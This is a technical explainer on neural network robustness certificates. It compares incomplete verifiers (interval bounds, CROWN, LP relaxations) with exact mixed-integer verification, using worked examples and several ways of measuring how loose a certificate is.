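# How loose are cheap robustness certificates? Measuring incomplete neural network verifiers against exact answers

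## Robustness certificates and exact verification

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network correctly classifies an input and every other input within a stated distance of it. Such proofs are needed because networks misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that a person can hardly tell from ordinary ones. Researchers have proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time, but newer attacks have broken a good number of them. A certificate rules out every attack within the stated distance, including attacks not yet invented. Programs called verifiers produce these certificates. Fast verifiers can handle fairly large networks but fail to certify many inputs that are safe. Slow verifiers settle every case, provided the network is small or simple enough. Running both on the same network shows how much robustness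 the fast one misses.

### The classifier, the ball and the margin

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks with one particular activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give the standard definition. The network is a sequence of layers, and layer $k$ turns the output $h^{k-1}$ of the layer before it into

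$$h^{k} = \sigma(W^{k} h^{k-1} + b^{k}),$$

where training has fixed the weights $W^k$ and the biases $b^k$, and $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is a neuron. A neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two states, the whole network is just a linear function of its input plus a constant, so a ReLU network is a patchwork of flat pieces. The last layer usually has no ReLU. It outputs one score $f_j$ for each class $j$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

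For a test image $x$ with correct class $c$ and a radius ε, the l-infinity ball around $x$ (geometrically a cube) contains every image $x'$ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of $x$ by at most ε. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ε = 0.1 lets all the pixels change at once by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, each in whichever direction most favours a wrong classification.

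The margin at $x'$ is the score of the correct class minus the best score among its rivals:

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x').$$

The input $x$ is robust if the minimum margin over the ball is positive. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are robust. An input that the network misclassifies counts as not robust, because the ball includes $x$ itself.

### What verifiers and attacks can answer

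Finding that minimum exactly is hard, and there are two approaches. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) describe the difference using the set of all score vectors that inputs in the ball can produce.

An incomplete verifier replaces this set with a larger one that is easier to handle. If the worst point of the larger set has a positive margin, so does every real output, and the certificate is valid. If the worst point has a negative margin, the verifier returns "unknown", because that point may not be a real output. A complete, or exact, verifier works with the true set. Given enough time, it returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample, which is an image in the ball that the network misclassifies. Both kinds of verifier are sound, meaning they never certify an input that is not robust.

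Attacks search the ball for a misclassified image instead of trying to prove that there is none. The usual choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the ball and repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's loss, moving back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Any misclassified image it finds proves that the input is not robust, but if it finds none, the input may be robust or the search may have missed one.

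Counting over a test set gives four numbers, which always come in the same order:

$$\text{certified} \le \text{robust} \le \text{attack} \le \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a given verifier proves robust. Because the verifier is sound, this share is at most the robust accuracy. Attack accuracy is the share of inputs on which a given attack finds no misclassification. It is at least the robust accuracy, because no attack can succeed on a robust input. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation, and an attack can only lower it. Robust accuracy depends only on the network, the test set and ε. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, and attack accuracy on the attack, so either can change because the tool improved, even if the network is the same.

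As an example of the sizes involved, one network from Tjeng and colleagues has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. It was adversarially trained to classify MNIST digits, using images perturbed by PGD. With exact verification, they determined whether the network was robust at ε = 0.1 for every test image.

| Measure | Method | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | no perturbation | 95.98% |
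| Attack accuracy | PGD | 90.97% |
| Robust accuracy | complete verifier | 90.26% |
| Certified accuracy | best earlier incomplete verifier | 84.59% |

The attack's upper bound on robust accuracy, 90.97%, was within a percentage point of the exact figure here, while the certificate's lower bound, 84.59%, was 5.67 points below it. Without the exact figure, we would know only that robust accuracy lay between these two bounds.

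### Exact verification as a mixed-integer program

The exact figure came from a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial and free solvers for such programs have existed for decades. Most of the verification problem is already linear, because the ball sets upper and lower limits on each pixel and each layer applies weights and biases. Only the ReLUs and the maximum in the definition of the margin are nonlinear.

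Let $z$ be the input to one ReLU and $y = \max(0, z)$ its output, and suppose that $z$ stays between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ throughout the ball. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and $y = z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive and $y = 0$. Either way the ReLU reduces to a linear equation, and the neuron is stable. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the program needs a variable $a$ to record which of the two states it is in:

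$$y \ge z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $a = 0$, the third constraint becomes $y \le 0$, which together with $y \ge 0$ forces $y = 0$. When $a = 1$, the fourth becomes $y \le z$, which together with $y \ge z$ forces $y = z$. The constraints therefore encode the ReLU exactly, using one binary variable per unstable neuron. The maximum over rival classes requires a few more binary variables, though Tjeng and colleagues first drop every class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

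The bounds $l$ and $u$ come from the same fast methods that incomplete verifiers use. Loose bounds slow verification without making the final answer wrong, because a neuron that is really stable can look unstable and need a binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with the fastest bounds and compute tighter ones only where the sign of $z$ is still undetermined. Restricting the bounds to the ball also saves time. On one convolutional MNIST network, mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images instead.

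Suppose now that $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. The program becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly, but the constraints no longer pin $y$ down. Eliminating $a$ from the third and fourth constraints leaves

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the plane of $z$ and $y$ this is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the true output at $z = 0$ is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle and minimising the margin gives the LP bound, one of the standard incomplete methods. This bound is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive bound proves that the true minimum is also positive.

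Branch-and-bound closes the gap between the two. It starts from a relaxation such as the LP bound. If the bound is positive, the input is robust. If not, the algorithm picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. Neither case needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron, so the bounds tend to improve. The algorithm then splits any case whose bound is still not positive. If it finds a real input with a negative margin, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise the splitting must stop once every neuron has a fixed state, because the network is then linear and the bound is exact. Mixed-integer programming solvers work in much the same way, solving one linear program for each case. An incomplete verifier based on such a relaxation amounts to a branch-and-bound search that stops before the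 first split.

### Why exact answers are scarce

With $k$ unstable neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, and no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets given linear constraints, for example whether some input in a given ball is assigned a wrong class. The problem is in NP because running the network once on such an input is enough to check it. To show that the problem is also NP-hard, they translated 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, into a question about a ReLU network. An algorithm that verified every network quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems quickly.

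The original proof had flaws. For example, it let the input be any real number, with no limit on the digits needed to write it down. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Verification is therefore hard in the worst case even for shallow networks, although depth makes it harder in practice.

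Approximating the exact answer is also hard. Some verifiers return a certified radius, a distance within which no misclassified input exists, but this can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest one. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor better than about $\ln n$ of the true distance on every network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9. The theorem covers perturbations measured by the sum of the changes to all pixels (the l1 norm), not the largest single change, so it does not carry over directly to the balls defined above. Still, it suggests that we should not expect a useful general guarantee of how tight a fast verifier is, so its looseness on the networks people train needs to be measured.

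The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT takes exponential time. It was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), while P versus NP remains open. The refutation removes the basis for Weng and colleagues' corollary bounding the running time of approximate verification, but it does not affect the two results above. It does not provide a faster verifier either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

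NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast verification of trained networks. In the first experiments, however, some checks took hours. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex splits on a neuron only when it has to, and it never needed nested splits on anything close to all 300, but checking one property of one network still took 50 hours. Checking local robustness around a single input took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

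Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Verifying the 400-neuron network in the table on the full MNIST test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores. Verification time depended far more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. They compared two convolutional networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs, again at ε = 0.1. The first came from certified training, which minimises a verifier's bound on the worst-case loss, and averaged 121 unstable neurons and 3.5 seconds per image. The second came from adversarial training and averaged 546 unstable neurons and 136 seconds.

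A certified-trained network with 107,496 ReLUs left only 0.31% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, undecided after twenty minutes each, but it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed images. A network with 500 ReLUs, about 300 of them unstable, was trained against a different kind of bound and left 16% of MNIST images undecided under the same time limit. Exact answers therefore exist mainly for networks that are small or that training has made easy to verify, and these may not resemble the networks whose certificates people most want to evaluate.

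In the table above, the incomplete verifier failed to certify 11.39% of the test images even though the network classified them correctly. About half of those images were robust. PGD had already found counterexamples for many of the others. Of the images that neither PGD nor the incomplete verifier could settle, 89% were robust. Those figures describe one network at one radius. For other networks, radii and verifiers, how often is the input robust when an incomplete verifier returns "unknown"?

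## How interval, linear and LP bounds lose precision

How often an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" on a robust input depends on how far its lower bound falls below the true minimum margin. A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to run the standard methods by hand and see where they lose precision. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-ε, ε]$, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad m = c - h_1 - h_2,$$

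where $m$ is the margin and $c$ a constant. Write $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the inputs to the two ReLUs.

The margin is smallest where $h_1 + h_2$ is largest. If both neurons are active, the sum is $2x_1$. If only one is active, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. Each of these is at most $2ε$, and the corner $x_1 = x_2 = ε$ reaches that value with $h_1 = 2ε$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the exact maximum is $2ε$. With $c = 1.2$, the network is robust at every radius below 0.6.

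### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes one interval per neuron through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an efficient form of it. Suppose that the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie between the vectors $l$ and $u$. The algorithm first rewrites these intervals as centres and radii, then moves both through the layer:

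$$\mu = \frac{l + u}{2}, \quad r = \frac{u - l}{2}, \quad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad r' = |W|\,r.$$

Here $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. An input that moves by up to $r_i$ can move a neuron by up to $|w_i| r_i$ in either direction, and in the worst case all the inputs move it in the same direction, so the contributions add. The new interval runs from $\mu' - r'$ to $\mu' + r'$. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the interval for its output. The algorithm repeats this for each layer, and the whole procedure takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

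At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues write the margin as a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and then bound that sum, instead of bounding each class score separately and subtracting. Suppose the correct class scores $2h_1$ and its rival scores $h_1$, with $h_1$ between 0 and $2ε$. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least $0 - 2ε = -2ε$, because it uses $h_1 = 0$ in one score and $h_1 = 2ε$ in the other. Subtracting first gives a margin of $h_1$, which is at least 0.

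In the two-neuron example the margin is already in this merged form. Both inputs have centre 0 and radius $ε$, and the weight matrix has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Taking absolute values of the weights removes the only difference between the two neurons, so both get the interval $[-2ε, 2ε]$, which becomes $[0, 2ε]$ after the ReLU. The interval bound on $h_1 + h_2$ is therefore $4ε$, twice the true maximum, and with $c = 1.2$ it certifies only radii below 0.3.

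Each of the two intervals is exact by itself. But $h_1$ reaches $2ε$ only when $x_2 = ε$, and $h_2$ reaches $2ε$ only when $x_2 = -ε$, so no input produces both values. The intervals don't capture this conflict. Interval bounds also lose the relation between a ReLU's input $z$ and its output $h$. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) draws this as a rectangle in the plane of $z$ and $h$, in which any value of $z$ can occur with any value of $h$. In the example, the rectangle has four times the area of the triangle that the LP bound uses.

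The same thing happens in less symmetrical networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) works through a small network by hand and reports an interval bound of $[-56, 32]$ on the output. The true range, computed with mixed-integer programming, is $[-33, 18.89]$, so the interval bound is 1.7 times as wide as the true range.

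### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the ones before it. As *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains, they propagate symbolic expressions, which capture dependencies that intervals omit. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, set out the general algorithm, CROWN. It needs an interval $[l, u]$ for the input of every ReLU, and it encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

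$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Stable ReLUs stay as they are. The algorithm then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. To bound the margin from below, replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line.
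3. Express each $z$ through the outputs of the layer before, and collect terms. Contributions that reach the same earlier neuron by different routes can cancel here.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the signs of the collected coefficients, until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the input, $a \cdot x + d$, that never exceeds the margin in the ball. In a ball centred at $x_0$, the minimum of this function is $a \cdot x_0 + d - ε \sum_i |a_i|$, so the method needs no optimisation solver. CROWN computes the intervals $[l, u]$ by applying the same procedure to every neuron of the second layer, then the third, and so on, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

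In the example, $l = -2ε$ and $u = 2ε$ for both neurons, so the upper lines are $h_1 \le z_1/2 + ε$ and $h_2 \le z_2/2 + ε$. Both outputs have a coefficient of $-1$ in the margin, so step 2 selects the upper lines:

$$m \;\ge\; c - \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} - 2ε \;=\; c - x_1 - 2ε \;\ge\; c - 3ε.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel before the algorithm computes the worst case. Interval propagation computes the worst case for each neuron first, so the terms cannot cancel. The bound on $h_1 + h_2$ falls from $4ε$ to $3ε$, and the certified radius rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The example has no biases, so every quantity scales with ε and the radius can be found by division. In general, the intervals and lines change with ε, and Zhang and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius by binary search.

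The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in the LP bound, and *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that it is the optimal convex relaxation from above. The optimal relaxation from below is the ReLU itself, which no single line can match because it bends. A line through the origin with slope 0 is exact for negative $z$, and one with slope 1 is exact for positive $z$. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) counts every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 as a "tightest" lower line, since none of them lies above another over the whole interval.

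The published methods differ mainly in how they pick this slope. Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues) makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope $u/(u-l)$. CROWN uses whichever of slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU, which is 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and 0 otherwise. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which came out of research on program analysis. DeepPoly uses the same relaxation as CROWN and gives the same bounds, according to *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024). A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes.

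On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that switching from Fast-Lin's slopes to CROWN's raised the average certified radius by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26%. These figures compare two incomplete verifiers with each other, so they don't measure how far either one's certified radius is from the true distance.

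### The LP bound

The LP bound keeps the whole triangle for each unstable ReLU, including both lower edges, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, so it doesn't require choosing a single lower slope in advance.

Each triangle depends on the interval $[l, u]$ of its neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed the tightest intervals that this relaxation can give. For the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic is exact. For each neuron in the second layer, they solved one linear program to minimise its input $z$ and another to maximise it, with triangles in place of the first layer's ReLUs. These bounds determine the second layer's triangles, which they then used in the linear programs for the third. After the last hidden layer, they solved one more program per rival class to bound the margin.

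A network with 10,000 hidden neurons may need nearly 20,000 linear programs for a single image. The programs within a layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues could run them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They also tested a faster version, which takes the neuron intervals from linear bounds and solves only the final programs. The term "LP bound" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

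In the example, maximising $h_1 + h_2$ puts both outputs on the upper edges of their triangles. The linear bounds use these same upper lines, so the LP bound is also $3ε$ and the certified radius is again 0.4. One solution is $x_1 = ε$, $x_2 = 0$, where the triangles allow both outputs to be $1.5ε$ although the real network gives $ε$ for each. The LP bound is no tighter here because the LP and the linear bounds differ only in the lower edges, which don't affect this maximum.

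### Reversing the task

If the two neurons instead favour the correct class, the margin is $0.2 + h_1 + h_2$, and verification now depends on the minimum of $h_1 + h_2$. ReLU outputs are never negative and both are zero at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, so the exact minimum is 0 and the network is robust at every radius. Interval bounds prove this because both intervals start at 0. The LP bound is also 0 because the relaxation includes the constraint $h \ge 0$.

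Linear bounds can fail at this easier task. The coefficients are now positive, so the algorithm substitutes the lower lines. With slope α for both neurons, it gets

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; \alpha(z_1 + z_2) \;=\; 2\alpha x_1 \;\ge\; -2\alpha ε.$$

CROWN's rule picks slope 1 because $u$ and $|l|$ are equal, which gives a bound of $-2ε$. The verifier therefore certifies only radii below 0.1, even though no perturbation can change the network's prediction. Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives a bound of $-ε$ and certifies radii below 0.2. Only slope 0 correctly certifies every radius.

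| Method | Upper bound on $h_1 + h_2$ | Certified radius for $1.2 - h_1 - h_2$ | Lower bound on $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $2ε$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| LP | $3ε$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear, lower slope 0 | $3ε$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear, lower slope 1/2 (Fast-Lin) | $3ε$ | 0.4 | $-ε$ |
| Linear, lower slope 1 (CROWN) | $3ε$ | 0.4 | $-2ε$ |
| Interval | $4ε$ | 0.3 | 0 |

CROWN's rule is also unstable at this point. If the upper ends of the intervals were slightly below $2ε$, the rule would switch to slope 0 and the bound would jump from $-2ε$ to 0. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the general effect, in which a small change in a neuron's interval can greatly change DeepPoly's output bounds.

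Always using slope 0 can also give a loose bound, as the minimum of $h_1 + h_2 - 2x_1$ shows. Since $h_1 + h_2$ is at least $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, the exact minimum is 0, and slope 1 gives this value. Slope 0 gives $-2ε$ because it bounds each neuron below by 0, regardless of $x_1$. The LP is exact in both cases because it can use both edges.

### Which methods are provably ordered

Summaries of the field usually rank these methods by precision. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, for instance, calls IBP the fastest and loosest, puts DeepPoly in the middle, and calls α-CROWN slower but tightest. In the last column of the table above, the interval bound beats two of the linear bounds, which contradicts part of this ranking, but some of the ordering holds on every network.

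The LP bound is never looser than the interval or linear bound when its neuron intervals come from earlier LPs. A ReLU's triangle lies inside the interval rectangle and between the two lines of any linear bound with a slope from 0 to 1, so the LP searches a smaller set for its worst case. The same is true of the LPs that compute the neuron intervals, so the LP bounds remain at least as tight in every layer. No choice of slopes can therefore give a tighter bound than the LP, and this limit applies to all methods that relax one neuron at a time.

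Linear bounds whose lower line has slope 0 at every unstable neuron are never looser than interval bounds. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves this by showing that IBP is a special case of CROWN. If both lines are flat, at heights 0 and $u$, backward substitution reproduces the interval bound. The usual sloped upper line is never above the flat one, and tighter lines never loosen the final bounds. The argument fails if the lower line has positive slope, because that line falls below 0 wherever $z$ is negative. As a result, neither CROWN with its usual slopes nor interval bounds are always tighter than the other. The same is true of CROWN and Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin does better in the table, but for a single neuron with input between $-3$ and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 0 and Fast-Lin's is $-0.75$.

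How much this matters on real networks depends on how they were trained. On an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's usual slopes mostly gave tighter bounds than slope 0, and that both were far tighter than intervals. They also tested 100 images at a radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained to minimise the interval bound. Interval bounds certified 29.90% of them. A variant of CROWN that needs less computation, and substitutes back through only one layer at a time, certified none with CROWN's slopes. Its lower bound on the margin averaged about $-246{,}000$, compared with $+2.1$ for the interval bound. Changing only the slopes to 0 raised the share this variant certified to 29.95%.

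CROWN itself needed too much memory for that network, more than 12 GB on the GPU for a single image. Hybrids are less demanding. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) explains that CROWN-IBP, as implemented in the verification tool auto_LiRPA, takes all the neuron intervals from IBP and makes a single backward pass for the margin, whereas CROWN makes a separate backward pass for every intermediate layer. With CROWN's slopes, CROWN-IBP is not provably tighter or looser than either CROWN or IBP, though its precision tends to fall between theirs. On Lyu and colleagues' network, it certified 14.34% of the images, less than half as many as plain IBP did.

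Which bound is tighter can also reverse with depth. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compared CROWN with interval bounds on an architecture designed for easy verification. CROWN was tighter at two and three layers, but interval bounds were tighter at six and eight. Since both bounds are valid, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one with little extra computation.

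### Three sources of loss

The interval bound of $4ε$ exceeds the true maximum by $2ε$, and the example shows where this excess comes from.

Half of the looseness comes from ignoring the correlation between neurons. The interval method sets $x_2$ to $ε$ for one neuron and to $-ε$ for the other. Linear bounds express both neurons in terms of the same $x_2$, which cancels and reduces the looseness by one $ε$.

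The other half comes from taking convex hulls one neuron at a time. The triangle for each $h_i$ depends only on the interval of $z_i$, and together the two intervals allow every pair $(z_1, z_2)$ in a square. Real inputs produce only the pairs in the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2ε$, which has half the square's area. The separate triangles give $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2ε$. A hull of both neurons over the diamond would give $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + ε$, whose maximum is the exact answer, $2ε$. The LP can't reach this tighter bound because the inequality isn't among its constraints and doesn't follow from them.

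Splitting the input region also removes this loss. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a suitable finite partition leaves the LP with no error. Here, cutting the input square along its two diagonals is enough. Neither neuron changes state within any of the four pieces, so the LP is exact on each, and the largest of the four answers is $2ε$. Larger networks would need too many pieces, so Anderson and colleagues use coarser partitions. They also proved that finding the two-piece partition that most reduces the LP's error is NP-hard.

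Loose early bounds widen later ones, a loss that appears only once there is a second layer. The second-layer neuron $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$ is an example. Its true input range is $[0, 2ε]$, so it is stable and $g$ equals $h_1 + h_2$. CROWN computes the range $[-2ε, 3ε]$ from the two bounds above, so it treats the neuron as unstable and replaces the exact equation with a pair of lines. The upper line has slope 3/5 and allows $g$ to be $1.2ε$ when its input is 0, although the true output there is 0. The LP computes $[0, 3ε]$ and intervals give $[0, 4ε]$. Both upper limits are too high, but the ranges still correctly show that the neuron is stable. Salman and colleagues point out that a relaxation incurs some gap at every such step, and that this can be a particular problem in very deep networks.

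## Ways to express the gap, and what counts as exact

A verifier certifies an image whenever its lower bound on the margin is positive, however loose that bound is. One way to measure looseness is therefore to count the robust images that a verifier fails to certify. Another is to compare radii or the widths of bounds directly. Two verifiers can rank differently under these measures.

### Counting images

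Take an invented test set of 100 images. The network classifies 90 of them correctly, an attack fails on 84, 80 are truly robust, and an incomplete verifier certifies 60. With $R$ for robust accuracy and $C$ for certified accuracy, the accuracy gap is

$$R - C = 80 - 60 = 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Many papers report errors instead, here a true error of 20% and a certified error of 40%. The difference is the same.

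The share of truly robust inputs left uncertified is

$$\frac{R - C}{R} = \frac{20}{80} = 25\%.$$

This is the chance that the verifier returns "unknown" when the image is robust. It differs from the chance that an image is robust when the verifier returns "unknown". The verifier fails to certify 30 of the correctly classified images, and 20 of those are robust, so this second chance is two in three.

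On a single network and test set, $R$ is fixed, so the gap and the missed share rank verifiers in the same order. The two rankings may differ when the results come from different networks. The gap cannot exceed $R$, so a network with low robust accuracy has a small gap even if the verifier is poor. For example, if a second network has a robust accuracy of 40% and a certified accuracy of 25%, its gap is only 15 points, but the verifier misses 37.5% of its robust images.

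Where no exact answer exists, attack accuracy is the obvious substitute for $R$. In the invented test set, this inflates the gap from 20 to 24 points because the attack missed four images that are not robust. The inflation is small on the 400-neuron network described earlier, where using PGD as the reference raises the gap from 5.67 to 6.38 points. It is much larger on a convolutional MNIST network with certified training for ε = 0.4, which Tjeng and colleagues also verified. At that radius, the network's robust accuracy was 51.02%, but its accuracy under PGD was 60.78%. The best earlier certificate covered 37.51% of the images, so the true gap was 13.51 points and the apparent gap 23.27. PGD with a single random start failed most often when the nearest misclassified image lay close to the edge of the ball.

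### Comparing radii

Both counts depend on the chosen ε. The radius ratio does not. For one image $x$ it is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{largest certified radius}}{\text{true distance to the nearest misclassified point}},$$

which is 1 for an exact method and smaller for a loose one. The denominator comes from the mixed-integer program described earlier, with a different objective. The solver now looks for a misclassified image and minimises the largest change to any pixel, which takes one extra continuous variable and no extra binary ones. A binary search over ε with a complete verifier gives the same answer.

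Suppose two verifiers, A and B, certify these radii for two images:

| | True distance | Certified by A | Certified by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Second image | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

At ε = 0.1 both images are robust. A certifies both and has no accuracy gap, while B certifies only the second and has a gap of 50 points. But B has the higher average radius ratio, 0.83 compared with 0.66 for A. At ε = 0.2 only the second image is robust, and only B certifies it, so B also has the smaller accuracy gap.

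*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* describes a measure that avoids choosing a radius, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. If a verifier that certifies an image at one radius also certifies it at every smaller radius, this area equals the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. The area is 0.115 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.21 for an exact verifier. In the experiments that the paper cites, interval bounds scored lowest and DeepPoly highest. Like the earlier comparison of CROWN with Fast-Lin, however, this ranking involves no exact answers.

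The method of averaging also affects the ratio. Dividing A's average certified radius by the average true distance gives 0.55, not 0.66. Tjeng and colleagues compared these averages over 100 images on two small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks. The best average certified radius was less than half the average true distance.

### Propagation tightness

Finding a radius ratio takes many verifier runs per image. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced propagation tightness, or τ, which takes less computation but applies only to interval bounds. It compares the width of the smallest box that contains every actual output with the width of the box that interval propagation computes.

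The definition is simplest for a deep linear network, which has layers but no ReLUs:

$$f(x) = W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} x.$$

Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, so it turns an input radius of ε into the output radii $|W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf{1}\,ε$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The smallest possible box comes from multiplying the matrices first and taking absolute values once, at the end. For output $i$, the ratio is

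$$\tau_i = \frac{\left(\,\left|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\right| \mathbf{1}\right)_i}{\left(\,|W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\, \mathbf{1}\right)_i}.$$

The radius ε cancels. Without its ReLUs, the two-neuron example from the previous section has

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is $(2, 0)$, and the product of the absolute values is $(2, 2)$, so τ = 2/4 = 1/2. The second entries differ because $x_2$ reaches the output by two routes with weights 1 and −1, which cancel in the first product but add to 2 when absolute values are taken.

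Interval bounds are exact, with τ = 1, only if no such cancellation occurs anywhere. In a two-layer linear network, this means that all routes with nonzero weight from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. Mao and colleagues showed that under this condition, if the network has $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, one can choose only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the product matrix freely, or 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the width of both boxes by the same factor, so τ does not change.

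For a linear network with two classes, τ is also the radius ratio of interval bounds. Suppose the output is the margin, which equals $m_0$ at the centre of the ball and has true range $m_0 \pm gε$ for some constant $g$. Interval propagation gives the range $m_0 \pm gε/\tau$. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the network is robust up to radius $m_0/g$, and interval bounds certify it up to $\tau m_0/g$.

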